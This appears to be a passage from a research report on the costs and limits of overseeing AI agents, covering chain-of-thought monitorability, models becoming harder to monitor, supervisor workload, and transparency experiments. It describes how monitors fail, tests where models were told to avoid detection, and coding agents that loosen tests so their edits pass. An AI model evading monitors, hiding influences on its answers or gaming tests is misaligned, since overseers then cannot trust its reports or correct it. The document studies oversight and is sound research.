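A monitor does not need complete faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow every step. Guan and colleagues measure monitorability instead of faithfulness for this reason, and because faithfulness is hard or even impossible to measure directly.

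A monitor can also fail when it has all the relevant information. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in a test where language models analysed code for security flaws. Three other models saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the tested models, the judges' verdict matched the human rating in 42% of cases, whereas answering "correct" every time would have matched in 53%. Across three of the tested models, the judges recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. All three judges accepted a claim that a certain kind of character in a text would overflow the program's memory, although the functions involved all stop reading at that character.

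In a separate experiment with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa.

Li and colleagues also distinguish raw reasoning from the summary a provider may show instead. A summary can leave out hesitation and reversals, which can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but it matters to a developer who sees only the summary.

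### Training a model to reason more briefly

Engineers can train a model to write less instead of cutting its text afterwards. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried three methods of doing this on three small open models. The first cut off any response that exceeded a fixed length. The second stated a target length in the prompt and penalised departures from it. The third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

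They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. If an observer is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 30%. The untrained models scored between 30% and 38%. Training significantly lowered the score in 11 of 15 settings. In one model, the reasoning became about 70% shorter and the score fell from 38% to around 21%.

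Most of the loss came from less consistent answers, which no explanation could offset. One model, asked to predict diabetes from patient records, originally relied almost entirely on glucose. It predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic level and no diabetes for 99% of the rest. After training, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with a prediabetic level and a quarter of its answers for patients with a normal level. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed from it.

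Monitorability declined less. The trained models acknowledged influences on their answers about as often as before, except where training had shortened the reasoning very heavily. In those cases, the decline depended on how much the reasoning had been shortened, not on its final length, so a model with longer reasoning could still be much less monitorable than one with shorter reasoning. In one setting, though, training shortened the reasoning by 65% and still raised faithfulness from 30% to 33%. Admitting that a user's suggestion influenced an answer may take one sentence, whereas justifying a medical diagnosis can take thousands of tokens. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on competition mathematics, and much larger models may respond differently.

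### Asking the agent afterwards

If the original reasoning doesn't give enough information, a supervisor can ask for more. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI asked follow-up questions to models that had just finished a task and still had their reasoning and answer in the conversation. One question was "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" The model reasoned again before replying.

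The follow-ups generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned at low effort, and repeating the question improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies, without the reasoning behind them. The developer could ask the third agent, "Did you check whether the payment service itself was at fault?" The reply would be a report written for the developer, and judging by OpenAI's results, it would probably reveal less than the reasoning the agent writes before replying.

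OpenAI describes these results as preliminary because it tried only a few forms of question. The method is economical in that it needs extra tokens only for actions someone has reason to doubt, but someone has to notice those actions first. The agent's original context also has to be available, so the cost of rereading the conversation still applies, with or without the cache.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

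OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. The decline also appeared in the evaluations from the 2025 study, which did not include that instruction.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor reading only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor for most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap in the monitor's performance was particularly large when both models ran at medium effort, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter.

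The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, adding the patient's opinion changed the model's answers, yet its written reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to that opinion. Brevity does not explain this, and writing more of the same kind of reasoning would not fix it.

A monitor that saw only Astra's actions and final outputs did better than it had with the predecessor. Some of the improvement came from quirks of the evaluations, but in two environments Astra's final answers did acknowledge the influence on them more often. A monitor with access to everything still generally did worse with Astra than with the predecessor.

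As Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks without any chain of thought. When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, reading that reasoning adds little cost beyond running the monitor. Once the model can solve the problem without the text, a designer who wants to read its reasoning has to pay for tokens that the task no longer requires.

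Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. The 2025 finding that most leading reasoning models are fairly monitorable therefore needs rechecking for each new model.

### What imperfect evidence is worth

The reasoning is still useful, since even incomplete evidence can improve decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model evaluated, the model's explanations of its own answers helped an observer predict its behaviour. The explanations also contained information about the model that an outside observer could not get any other way.

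As a practical standard, Davies and Bearman suggest comparing how much a monitor catches when it can read the reasoning with how much it catches from actions alone. Suppose the developer's agents loosen a test once every ten hours, and each such edit costs $200 to fix if nobody notices it. A monitor that sees only actions catches 40% of these edits. One that also reads the reasoning catches 60%, with no more false alarms. The extra 20 percentage points save an average of $4 an hour. At the output price of $20 per million tokens used earlier, $4 buys 200,000 tokens, or about 670 for each of the hour's 300 actions. The developer should be willing to pay up to that amount, less the cost of running the monitor and re-reading the text, for reasoning that the agents do not need for their work, even though the monitor still misses 40% of the bad edits.

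The calculation depends on the 60% figure being accurate for the mistake in question. If it is an average over many kinds of mistake, it can hide a much lower rate for the most harmful kind, as OpenAI's average hid the very low result on Scruples. In the payment case, the developer would need to measure how often the reasoning reveals a loosened test, and measure it again after changing the model, its reasoning effort or the instructions on length.

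## The supervisor's attention as a limited capacity

The five agents' reports cost about 49 cents an hour in computing power. They total 12,000 words an hour, which take the developer 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, not counting time to think about them or correct anything. At $60 an hour, the reading costs $50, about a hundred times as much as generating the reports.

The ten minutes left over each hour are enough for only five two-minute checks, or one for every 60 actions. If the developer spends two minutes checking a file after a suspicious edit, ten reports arrive in the meantime. The developer can read six reports a minute, but five more come in, so clearing those ten takes another ten minutes. If more than one action in 60 needs such a check, the backlog keeps growing until the agents stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026),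 a framework written for the Australian government, lists saturated oversight of this kind among the failures that organisations should expect from groups of agents.

Real agents write much more than 40 words per action. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study of its workforce, estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's figures by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing, 26 in legal, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Reading everything is therefore not a workable way to supervise agents. However, these totals include all the text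 the agents generate, not just what they address to the employee, so they do not show that engineers are missing things they ought to read.

### How many systems one person can handle

The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula for the number of systems one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a system can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back up. Then:

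systems per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the developer can attend to five other agents before returning to it. One developer can therefore supervise 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 agents.

Time spent reading explanations counts as interaction time. If longer explanations raise interaction time from two minutes to four, the number of agents one supervisor can handle falls to 10 / 4 + 1 = 3.5. But if they also let the supervisor leave each agent alone for 20 minutes, the number returns to 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. By this measure, an explanation lets a supervisor handle more agents when it lengthens neglect time by a larger factor than interaction time.

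If an agent has a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, each minute added to the interaction must add more than five minutes of neglect time for the supervisor to handle more agents. An explanation that takes one minute to read and adds three minutes of neglect time would reduce the number of agents from 6 to 5.3. The requirement rises with the agent's independence, so by this measure explanations are hardest to justify for the agents that need the least help. If an agent can already work alone for an hour and needs two minutes of attention, an extra minute of reading must add more than 30 minutes of neglect time.

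An explanation lengthens neglect time only if the developer acts on it. For instance, a developer who reads that the payment service needs 12 seconds to answer might tell the agent to leave the tests alone and look at the payment code, which could keep it on course for longer. The developer might also just feel reassured and stay away for 20 minutes. If the agent still goes wrong after ten minutes, it spends half its time doing unacceptable work, and the developer appears to be managing six agents but has the capacity for 3.5.

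The formula also assumes that the supervisor turns to each system the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators in charge of several unmanned aircraft, corrected this by adding waiting time to interaction time:

systems per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A system may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. If each agent waits two minutes on average, the developer can supervise 10 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5 of them instead of 6. A good report can shorten the wait. An alert that takes 15 seconds to read but cuts the wait from two minutes to 30 seconds would raise that number from 3.5 to 4.6.

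A poorly written request can take the supervisor longer to deal with. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer whose agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same alarm, like someone who asks for a juice box to be opened as if they had cut a finger. When every request looks equally urgent, the developer has to open each one to find out which matters, and serious problems wait behind trivial ones.

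Press accounts of the Anthropic study differ on how much time agents spend waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Hale's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (2026) both report that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) instead reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of session delays, which could be a small part of the session. Hochstein's account, in which agents wait for longer than they work, fits the first claim better.

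A figure of 80% may not indicate a serious problem. With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, the developer would have to run 25 agents at once before each was working only a fifth of the time. The figure may instead reflect employees leaving sessions open during meetings. An idle coding agent costs little apart from an expired cache, and Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle time would matter more for a drone, because hovering uses up its battery.

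Neglect time, how long an agent can run unattended before its work gets worse, is harder to observe. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic finding that Claude Code typically ran for about 45 seconds at a stretch without human intervention. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If 45 seconds were the neglect time and each interaction took 15 seconds, one person could supervise four agents. But 45 seconds is how long the agent typically ran, which may differ from its neglect time.

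### Explanations from several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied what happens when several systems give explanations at once. They recorded simulated search missions of about 90 seconds, each with four drones on the screen. When a drone changed its behaviour, for example by flying lower and slower because it had detected mist, the interface showed what had happened and how the drone was responding.

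The researchers analysed answers from 78 crowd workers with no experience of operating drones and seven people with drone experience. Each crowd worker watched a recording of one of five missions, while the experienced group watched all five. The recording froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and the viewers described what they thought was happening. The crowd workers also rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire, where higher scores mean a heavier load.

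| Events in the mission | Were the drones right? | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One: person detected | No, it was an object | 66 |
| One: mist detected | Yes | 72.5 |
| Two: person and mist, explained briefly | One right, one wrong | 86 |
| Two: person and mist, explained in detail | One right, one wrong | 84.5 |
| Two: mechanical failure and a change of route | Yes, and one drone asked for help | 74 |

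The median score rose from 66 in the easiest mission to about 85 as the autonomous actions and their explanations multiplied. The study design does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the events, because every additional event came with its own explanation. The number of explanations alone does not account for the scores. The two missions with the highest scores also contained a mistake for the viewer to find, while the last mission, which had two events and no mistake, scored close to the mission with a single mist detection. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang think the last mission's score was lower because viewers did not have to look back and forth between the map and the video.

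A better comparison is between the two missions that had the same pair of events but explanations of different lengths. Their workload scores were almost equal. With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Since the 78 workers were spread over five missions, the gap is only a few people. If the gap is real, longer explanations made people miss more without making the work feel harder, so a supervisor's sense of being overloaded would be a poor guide to how long explanations should be.

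The workers also did less checking when they had more to follow. In the missions with one event, more than 80% looked at the drone's video to confirm its report, or said they wanted to. With simultaneous person and mist detections, only about 20% looked at the video from both drones, though most still checked one. The developer's equivalent would be to open one suspicious file and accept the other agents' reports as written.

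On average, the viewers could correctly report four details about the drones and their surroundings, regardless of how many events had occurred. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest limiting explanations to four pieces of information and, when several events happen at once, leaving out operational details such as exact changes in speed and altitude.

The viewers could not intervene, and they had little time to get used to the display in 90 seconds. Practice may help, since six of the seven experienced viewers noticed both drones' actions in the mission with brief explanations. However, five of them accepted the false sighting of a person in the first mission.

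### What happens when the system says too little

Turning the narration off would give the developer back the 50 minutes, but the developer would then have to find out what an agent had been doing before helping it. If that takes three minutes on top of the usual two, the interaction time is five minutes and the developer can supervise 10 / 5 + 1 = 3 agents, fewer than the 3.5 possible with the long explanations. In this example, the developer can supervise the most agents when they give short reports that can be absorbed within the original two minutes.

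Silence from the system also has slower effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: more capable automation leaves its operators with weaker skills and less awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. A report might restore their awareness of the current situation, but they get practice only by doing the work.

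A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments gives some statistical support for this. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of a system by how much of the task it automated, then correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse. More automation tended to improve performance when the system worked properly (+0.51). When the automation broke down and people had to take over, more automation tended to reduce both their performance (−0.34) and their situation awareness (−0.29). Five of eleven experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

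The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that analysed information with automation that chose what to do. For a developer, this is the difference between an agent that lists likely causes of a failing test and one that edits the test. Coding agents are well past the boundary between the two. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure comes from six experiments at most.

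These experiments varied how much the machine did, not how much it told its supervisor, so they do not show that more reporting would prevent the loss. The researchers looked for evidence that clearer displays had reduced it and found none, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed an effect. They suspect that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves. If so, 300 reports an hour would help little, because the supervisor still wouldn't be making the choices. The developer might learn more from deciding between two proposed fixes for the payment test than from reading about the fix the agent chose.

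Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that oversight itself degrades the overseer. They say a supervisor has to use the agent for their own purposes while judging its accuracy, its safety and the consequences of each step. The relevant material includes the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and messages to other agents, and it arrives faster than anyone can review it. People cope by taking shortcuts, and approval fatigue is one result. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut would be enough for a supervisor to approve the longer time limit, since that edit made the payment test pass.

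They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of the models' output. If tired supervisors approve poor work and those approvals become training data, later models may learn to produce more of it.

The argument about shortcuts is more convincing than the claim that supervising causes lasting harm. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues collect concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who watched it work, and they describe some of these findings as initial. Their position paper does not compare supervisors who received more or less information. The claim about lost practice is plausible even without that comparison, because a developer who stops writing payment code gets no practice at it, whatever the agents report.

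The proposed remedies also take up attention. They are interfaces that deliberately slow the person down at important moments, and organisations that rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. If the developer preserved their skills by writing code without the agents for an hour of each eight-hour day, this would take 12.5% of the time available for supervision. The developer might recover some of that time, because people who know the code can judge an edit faster.

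### What human oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and tokens 20% to 25%. Variable costs exclude infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. The consultancy based these estimates on its own client work and does not say how many banks they cover. The estimates also apply to work in which risk specialists review some of the cases. McKinsey notes that token costs are significant in tasks such as writing code, so the split would be different for the developer.

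On these figures, the bank spends about three times as much on people as on tokens. Halving the review work would lower its variable costs by 35% to 37.5%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for halving the price of tokens. McKinsey therefore advises companies to simplify reviews and reduce the number of exceptions that need one. For new customers opening accounts, it expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. If the cost shares above also held for that work and experts reviewed 15% of runs, a single review would cost about twenty times as much as the tokens for an average run. The estimate doesn't include how many errors the reviews catch, which a bank would need to know before cutting them.

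Anthropic's study, by Wilmers and colleagues, measures oversight in time rather than money. It found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Employees responded partly with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' activity visible. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein reports that the share was highest for infrastructure teams, at 29%.

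Sessions differ in length and employees also work without agents, so a share of sessions can't be read as a share of the working day. The same study found that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, but its authors suspect that the increase comes from more discussion of strategy, so it should not count as time spent supervising agents. Anthropic also sells agents and uses them far more heavily than most companies do.

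Some meta-work is meant to reduce later reading. Hochstein mentions employees who built an agent to sort requests from other agents. If our developer spent three hours on such a tool, it would cost $180. If it then saved ten minutes of reading, worth $10, in each hour of supervision, it would pay for itself after 18 hours of supervision, provided that the reports it held back did not need reading.

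## Trust, calibrated reliance and catching errors

The developer spends 50 minutes of every hour reading the agents' reports. It is hard to say what this reading achieves, partly because studies often treat trust, calibrated reliance and catching errors as a single outcome.

Reported trust is an attitude that researchers measure with a questionnaire. A supervisor shows calibrated reliance by accepting the system's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Error detection is the share of wrong answers that the supervisor notices. A developer who trusts the agents and approves every edit detects no errors, while one who rejects every edit lets no errors through but also throws away all the good work. Experiments usually count any rejection of a wrong answer as a detection, even if the person rejected it for a bad reason.

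Trust is a poor substitute for the other two measures. A meta-analysis cited by Short (2026) in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* found that when automation became more reliable, people's trust in it rose about twice as much as their dependence on it (how often they used it when it was available). Short also cites evidence that trust predicts dependence less well when people have a heavy workload, as the developer does.

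### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets weaker

Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 of the agents' edits, 90% of which are right. When the agents report only what they changed, the developer accepts 85% of the right edits and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. After the agents start adding explanations, the developer accepts 95% of the right edits but rejects only 40% of the wrong ones.

The table compares these two cases with a developer who approves everything unread. It assumes that rejecting a correct edit wastes two minutes of the developer's time, worth $2, and that approving a wrong edit costs $200.

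| Outcome of 1,000 reviews | Without explanations | With explanations | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right edits accepted | 765 | 855 | 900 |
| Right edits rejected | 135 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong edits rejected | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong edits accepted | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 82.5% | 89.5% | 90% |
| Cost of the mistakes | $8,270 | $12,090 | $20,000 |

Explanations raise accuracy by 7 percentage points, yet half as many errors again get through. Approving everything gives the highest accuracy and the highest cost. The reason is that average accuracy gives each kind of answer a weight equal to how common it is:

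accuracy = reliability × share of right answers accepted + (1 − reliability) × share of wrong answers rejected

The developer accepts right edits 10 percentage points more often, which adds 9 points to accuracy, and rejects wrong edits 20 points less often, which subtracts only 2. If the agents were right 99% of the time, a one-point gain on right edits would offset a 99-point loss on wrong ones.

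The explanations prevent 90 mistaken rejections but let through 20 more errors, so they reduce the total cost only if an error costs less than 4.5 times as much as a mistaken rejection. Here an error costs 100 times as much ($200 against $2), so the explanations increase the total cost.

Such figures can reflect changes in sensitivity, which is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, or in bias, which is how inclined the person is to agree whether or not the answer is right. Researchers calculate both by converting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers into units of the standard normal distribution. Sensitivity is the difference between the two converted rates, and bias is their average with the sign reversed.

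Without explanations, the developer accepts 85% of right edits and 40% of wrong ones. These rates convert to z-scores of 1.04 and −0.25, which give a sensitivity of 1.29 and a bias of −0.39. With explanations, the rates are 95% and 60%, the sensitivity is 1.39 and the bias is −0.95. The developer has become only slightly better at telling right edits from wrong ones, but much more inclined to accept edits.

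Detection is also harder to measure than accuracy because errors are rare. Estimating a detection rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 92 wrong answers. Collecting them takes about 920 reviews if the system is right 90% of the time, and about 9,200 if it is right 99% of the time.

### Accepting good advice more often

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured both kinds of decision. The researchers asked 131 undergraduates to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, adjusted for conditions such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle, and the students had 25 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. The software was right 75% of the time, and the researchers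 told the students it was only reasonably reliable.

For half the missions, the display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and, in bar graphs, how the software had adjusted the scores for the conditions. A careful reader could find the software's mistakes there, because the symbol for rain would be missing or the number beside it would be wrong.

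The 64 students who saw no further information had these average results:

| Measure | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

Overall accuracy works out at about 82% with the simpler display and 86.5% with the fuller one. Almost all of the gain came from students accepting more of the correct recommendations. They accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display, even though the fuller one contained the evidence against those recommendations. With the fuller display, students were better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (higher sensitivity), but they were also more biased towards agreeing.

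Trust also rose, even though the software was equally reliable in both conditions. The increase may have been deserved, since 2.29 is a low rating for an aid that is right three times out of four. But the increase does not show that the students had become better at recognising bad advice, and the rejection rates suggest they had not.

In 20 practice missions without the software, the same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time and taken 14 seconds. Practice came first, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software with the simpler display saved time without improving accuracy. The fuller display saved another second and improved accuracy slightly.

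The other 67 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had explained that this meant a 90% or a 60% chance of being right. The labels had no overall benefit. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations that came with lower confidence but only 64% of those that came with higher confidence, and the fuller display did not change this pattern. Agreeing more often with advice that is usually right is sensible, but it makes confident mistakes harder to catch.

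Warnings to be careful may not help much either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, which used a similar task, people whose trust did not match the software's performance were told to take their time and check the display. This instruction did not make their decisions more accurate.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used the same kind of vehicle task to test whether a fuller display makes up for a lack of time. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate and reported a heavier workload. The fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. In an invented example, the display might raise accuracy from 80% to 85% with 25 seconds and from 72% to 77% with 12, leaving the gap between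 the two conditions at 8 points.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that the improvement in that experiment again came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. The developer's agents send a report every 12 seconds on average, so if the developer had to rule on each action as it arrived, the time limit would be the same as in the hurried condition. Judging a code edit is also probably harder than choosing between two vehicles.

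### When extra information does help people reject bad advice

Extra information has sometimes improved the rejection of wrong advice. Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which participants chose between two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles, with advice from an agent. When the agent gave its reasons, participants accepted about 87% of its right recommendations, up from about 76%, and rejected about 67% of its wrong ones, up from about 55%. When the display also stated what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, rejection of wrong recommendations rose to 81%, while acceptance of right ones hardly changed, at 89%.

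The statement about fog and the label "somewhat confident" both indicate that the advice may be wrong, but only the statement about fog gives the person something specific to check. This may be why it helped and the label did not, though none of these experiments compared the two. For the payment test, "I have not checked whether the service is also slow for customers" would probably be more useful than "70% confident".

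In other studies, more transparency did not help people catch errors. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with several uncrewed vehicles in which more transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations and lowered their sensitivity. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* reports research on software that helps people look for cancer in mammograms. More accurate software led to fewer missed cancers, but more transparent software did not.

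### What the reviews found

Most reviews of such experiments favour transparency. The five studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence research agency mostly found that people performed better when they saw the agent's reasoning. Adding predictions or uncertainty did not reliably improve performance further. Three studies measured workload and found no effect. Three measured response time, and only one of them found that people took longer, in one of its experiments.

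In 2022, van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies. According to Short, they found that transparency improved performance overall, but that more transparency was not always better. Some experiments found no gain in accuracy, and none found a significant loss. This is only partly reassuring, because an average can hide a loss in detection.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) statistically combined results from multiple studies in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. They included 81 studies, according to Rajabiyazdi (2023) in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. Short gives the following effect sizes, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

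| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The overall reduction in errors is large, but supervisors matter most when the automation fails. In those cases, errors fell less than half as much as in routine work, while dependence rose about four times as much. The figures for errors and dependence may come from different experiments, so they do not show that the same people depended on the system more and still made fewer errors. They do suggest that designers should not use the overall reduction in errors to predict how well supervisors will handle failures.

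Tatasciore and colleagues interpret the reviews, including those by van de Merwe and Sargent, as showing that transparency can improve accuracy without slowing people down or adding to their workload.

Rajabiyazdi reached a more sceptical conclusion in her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. She found 46 experiments that met her criteria, 30 of which measured task performance. She then grouped experiments that made similar comparisons, such as adding one type of information to a display and leaving the rest unchanged. From one group of ten experiments, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

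Transparency may still have an effect, because ten experiments can easily miss a small average benefit. They would be much less likely to miss a consistent benefit as large as 0.99, so the small number of studies probably does not fully explain why the two analyses differ. The effect may vary widely between systems, or the two analyses may have combined different kinds of experiment.

Rajabiyazdi also points out that a designer needs to know what will happen in a new system, and can't learn this from an average alone. Suppose the average effect is a benefit of 0.4, but the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then the effect is between about −0.2 and +1.0 in 95% of systems, and performance gets worse in roughly one system in eleven. The designer would still have to test the new system, even though the average effect is positive.

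Her analysis is limited because some studies reported their data incompletely or in a form she could not use. She had also not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successful experiments more often than unsuccessful ones.

### Why the results differ

One cause is that researchers build transparency in different ways. In the convoy experiment from Bhaskara's review, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog. When the message also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. A study that compared only the shortest and longest messages would have found no significant difference and missed the benefit of giving a reason. Most experiments also tie the extra information to a recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency* raises the concern that this encourages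 people to agree with the machine, and that they might do better with the information alone.

Researchers also measure different things. Some report how often people accept right advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice, while others combine the two. One study in Bhaskara's review measured how much fuel participants used on a route, and they used more when the display added predictions to the agent's reasoning than when it showed the reasoning alone. Self-reports can be misleading. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study in which people who saw more of a model's reasoning performed worse but said they understood it better.

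The system's reliability also affects whether transparency helps. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues with vehicle recommendations that were right either 65% or 90% of the time. More transparency helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable software. People may not have examined the display closely when the advice was usually right. Results from an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time therefore may not apply to a coding agent that rarely fails.

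Some errors can't be detected from the explanation. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to use a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. The forecast was either 70% or 90% reliable, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it. In the first experiment, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is unpredictable. The raw data still matched the forecast, so participants couldn't have used it to find the error. In the second, the software sometimes miscalculated, so participants who saw the data could catch the error by noticing that the forecast didn't match it. People reported high trust in the forecasts with or without the data, and the data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable.

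The payment test has the same weakness as Short's first experiment. The explanation "The service needs about 12 seconds to answer" fits the decision to raise the time limit even if the slow answer is the fault the test was supposed to find. To check for that fault, the developer would have to look at the payment code, which the explanation does not describe.

For a supervisor of several systems, the most important difference between these studies may be how demanding the task was. The students in the vehicle experiments considered one recommendation at a time and had nothing else to do. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, describes an experiment in which 24 Army aviators managed several tasks at once on a computer. Software estimated their workload and could take over part of the work. Sessions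 differed in whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why, and in whether the aviators could choose when to hand over a task or the software forced the handover.

The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at managing the tasks together, monitoring the system, understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust. Control over the handover made more difference, since aviators who had it relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching it while it worked.

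Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the additional information by default and showing it on request or in particular phases of a flight. The study was small and focused on workload, awareness and trust, not on whether aviators caught wrong advice. But its setting is closer to the developer's than that of the vehicle experiments, because the developer has to divide attention between five agents and other work.

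### Whether people check the explanation

Giving people more information can also lead them to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave participants recommendations about uncrewed vehicles and let them verify the advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. When more money depended on a decision, participants verified more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Greater transparency led them to verify less and did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants may have treated the explanation as a check the software had already done.

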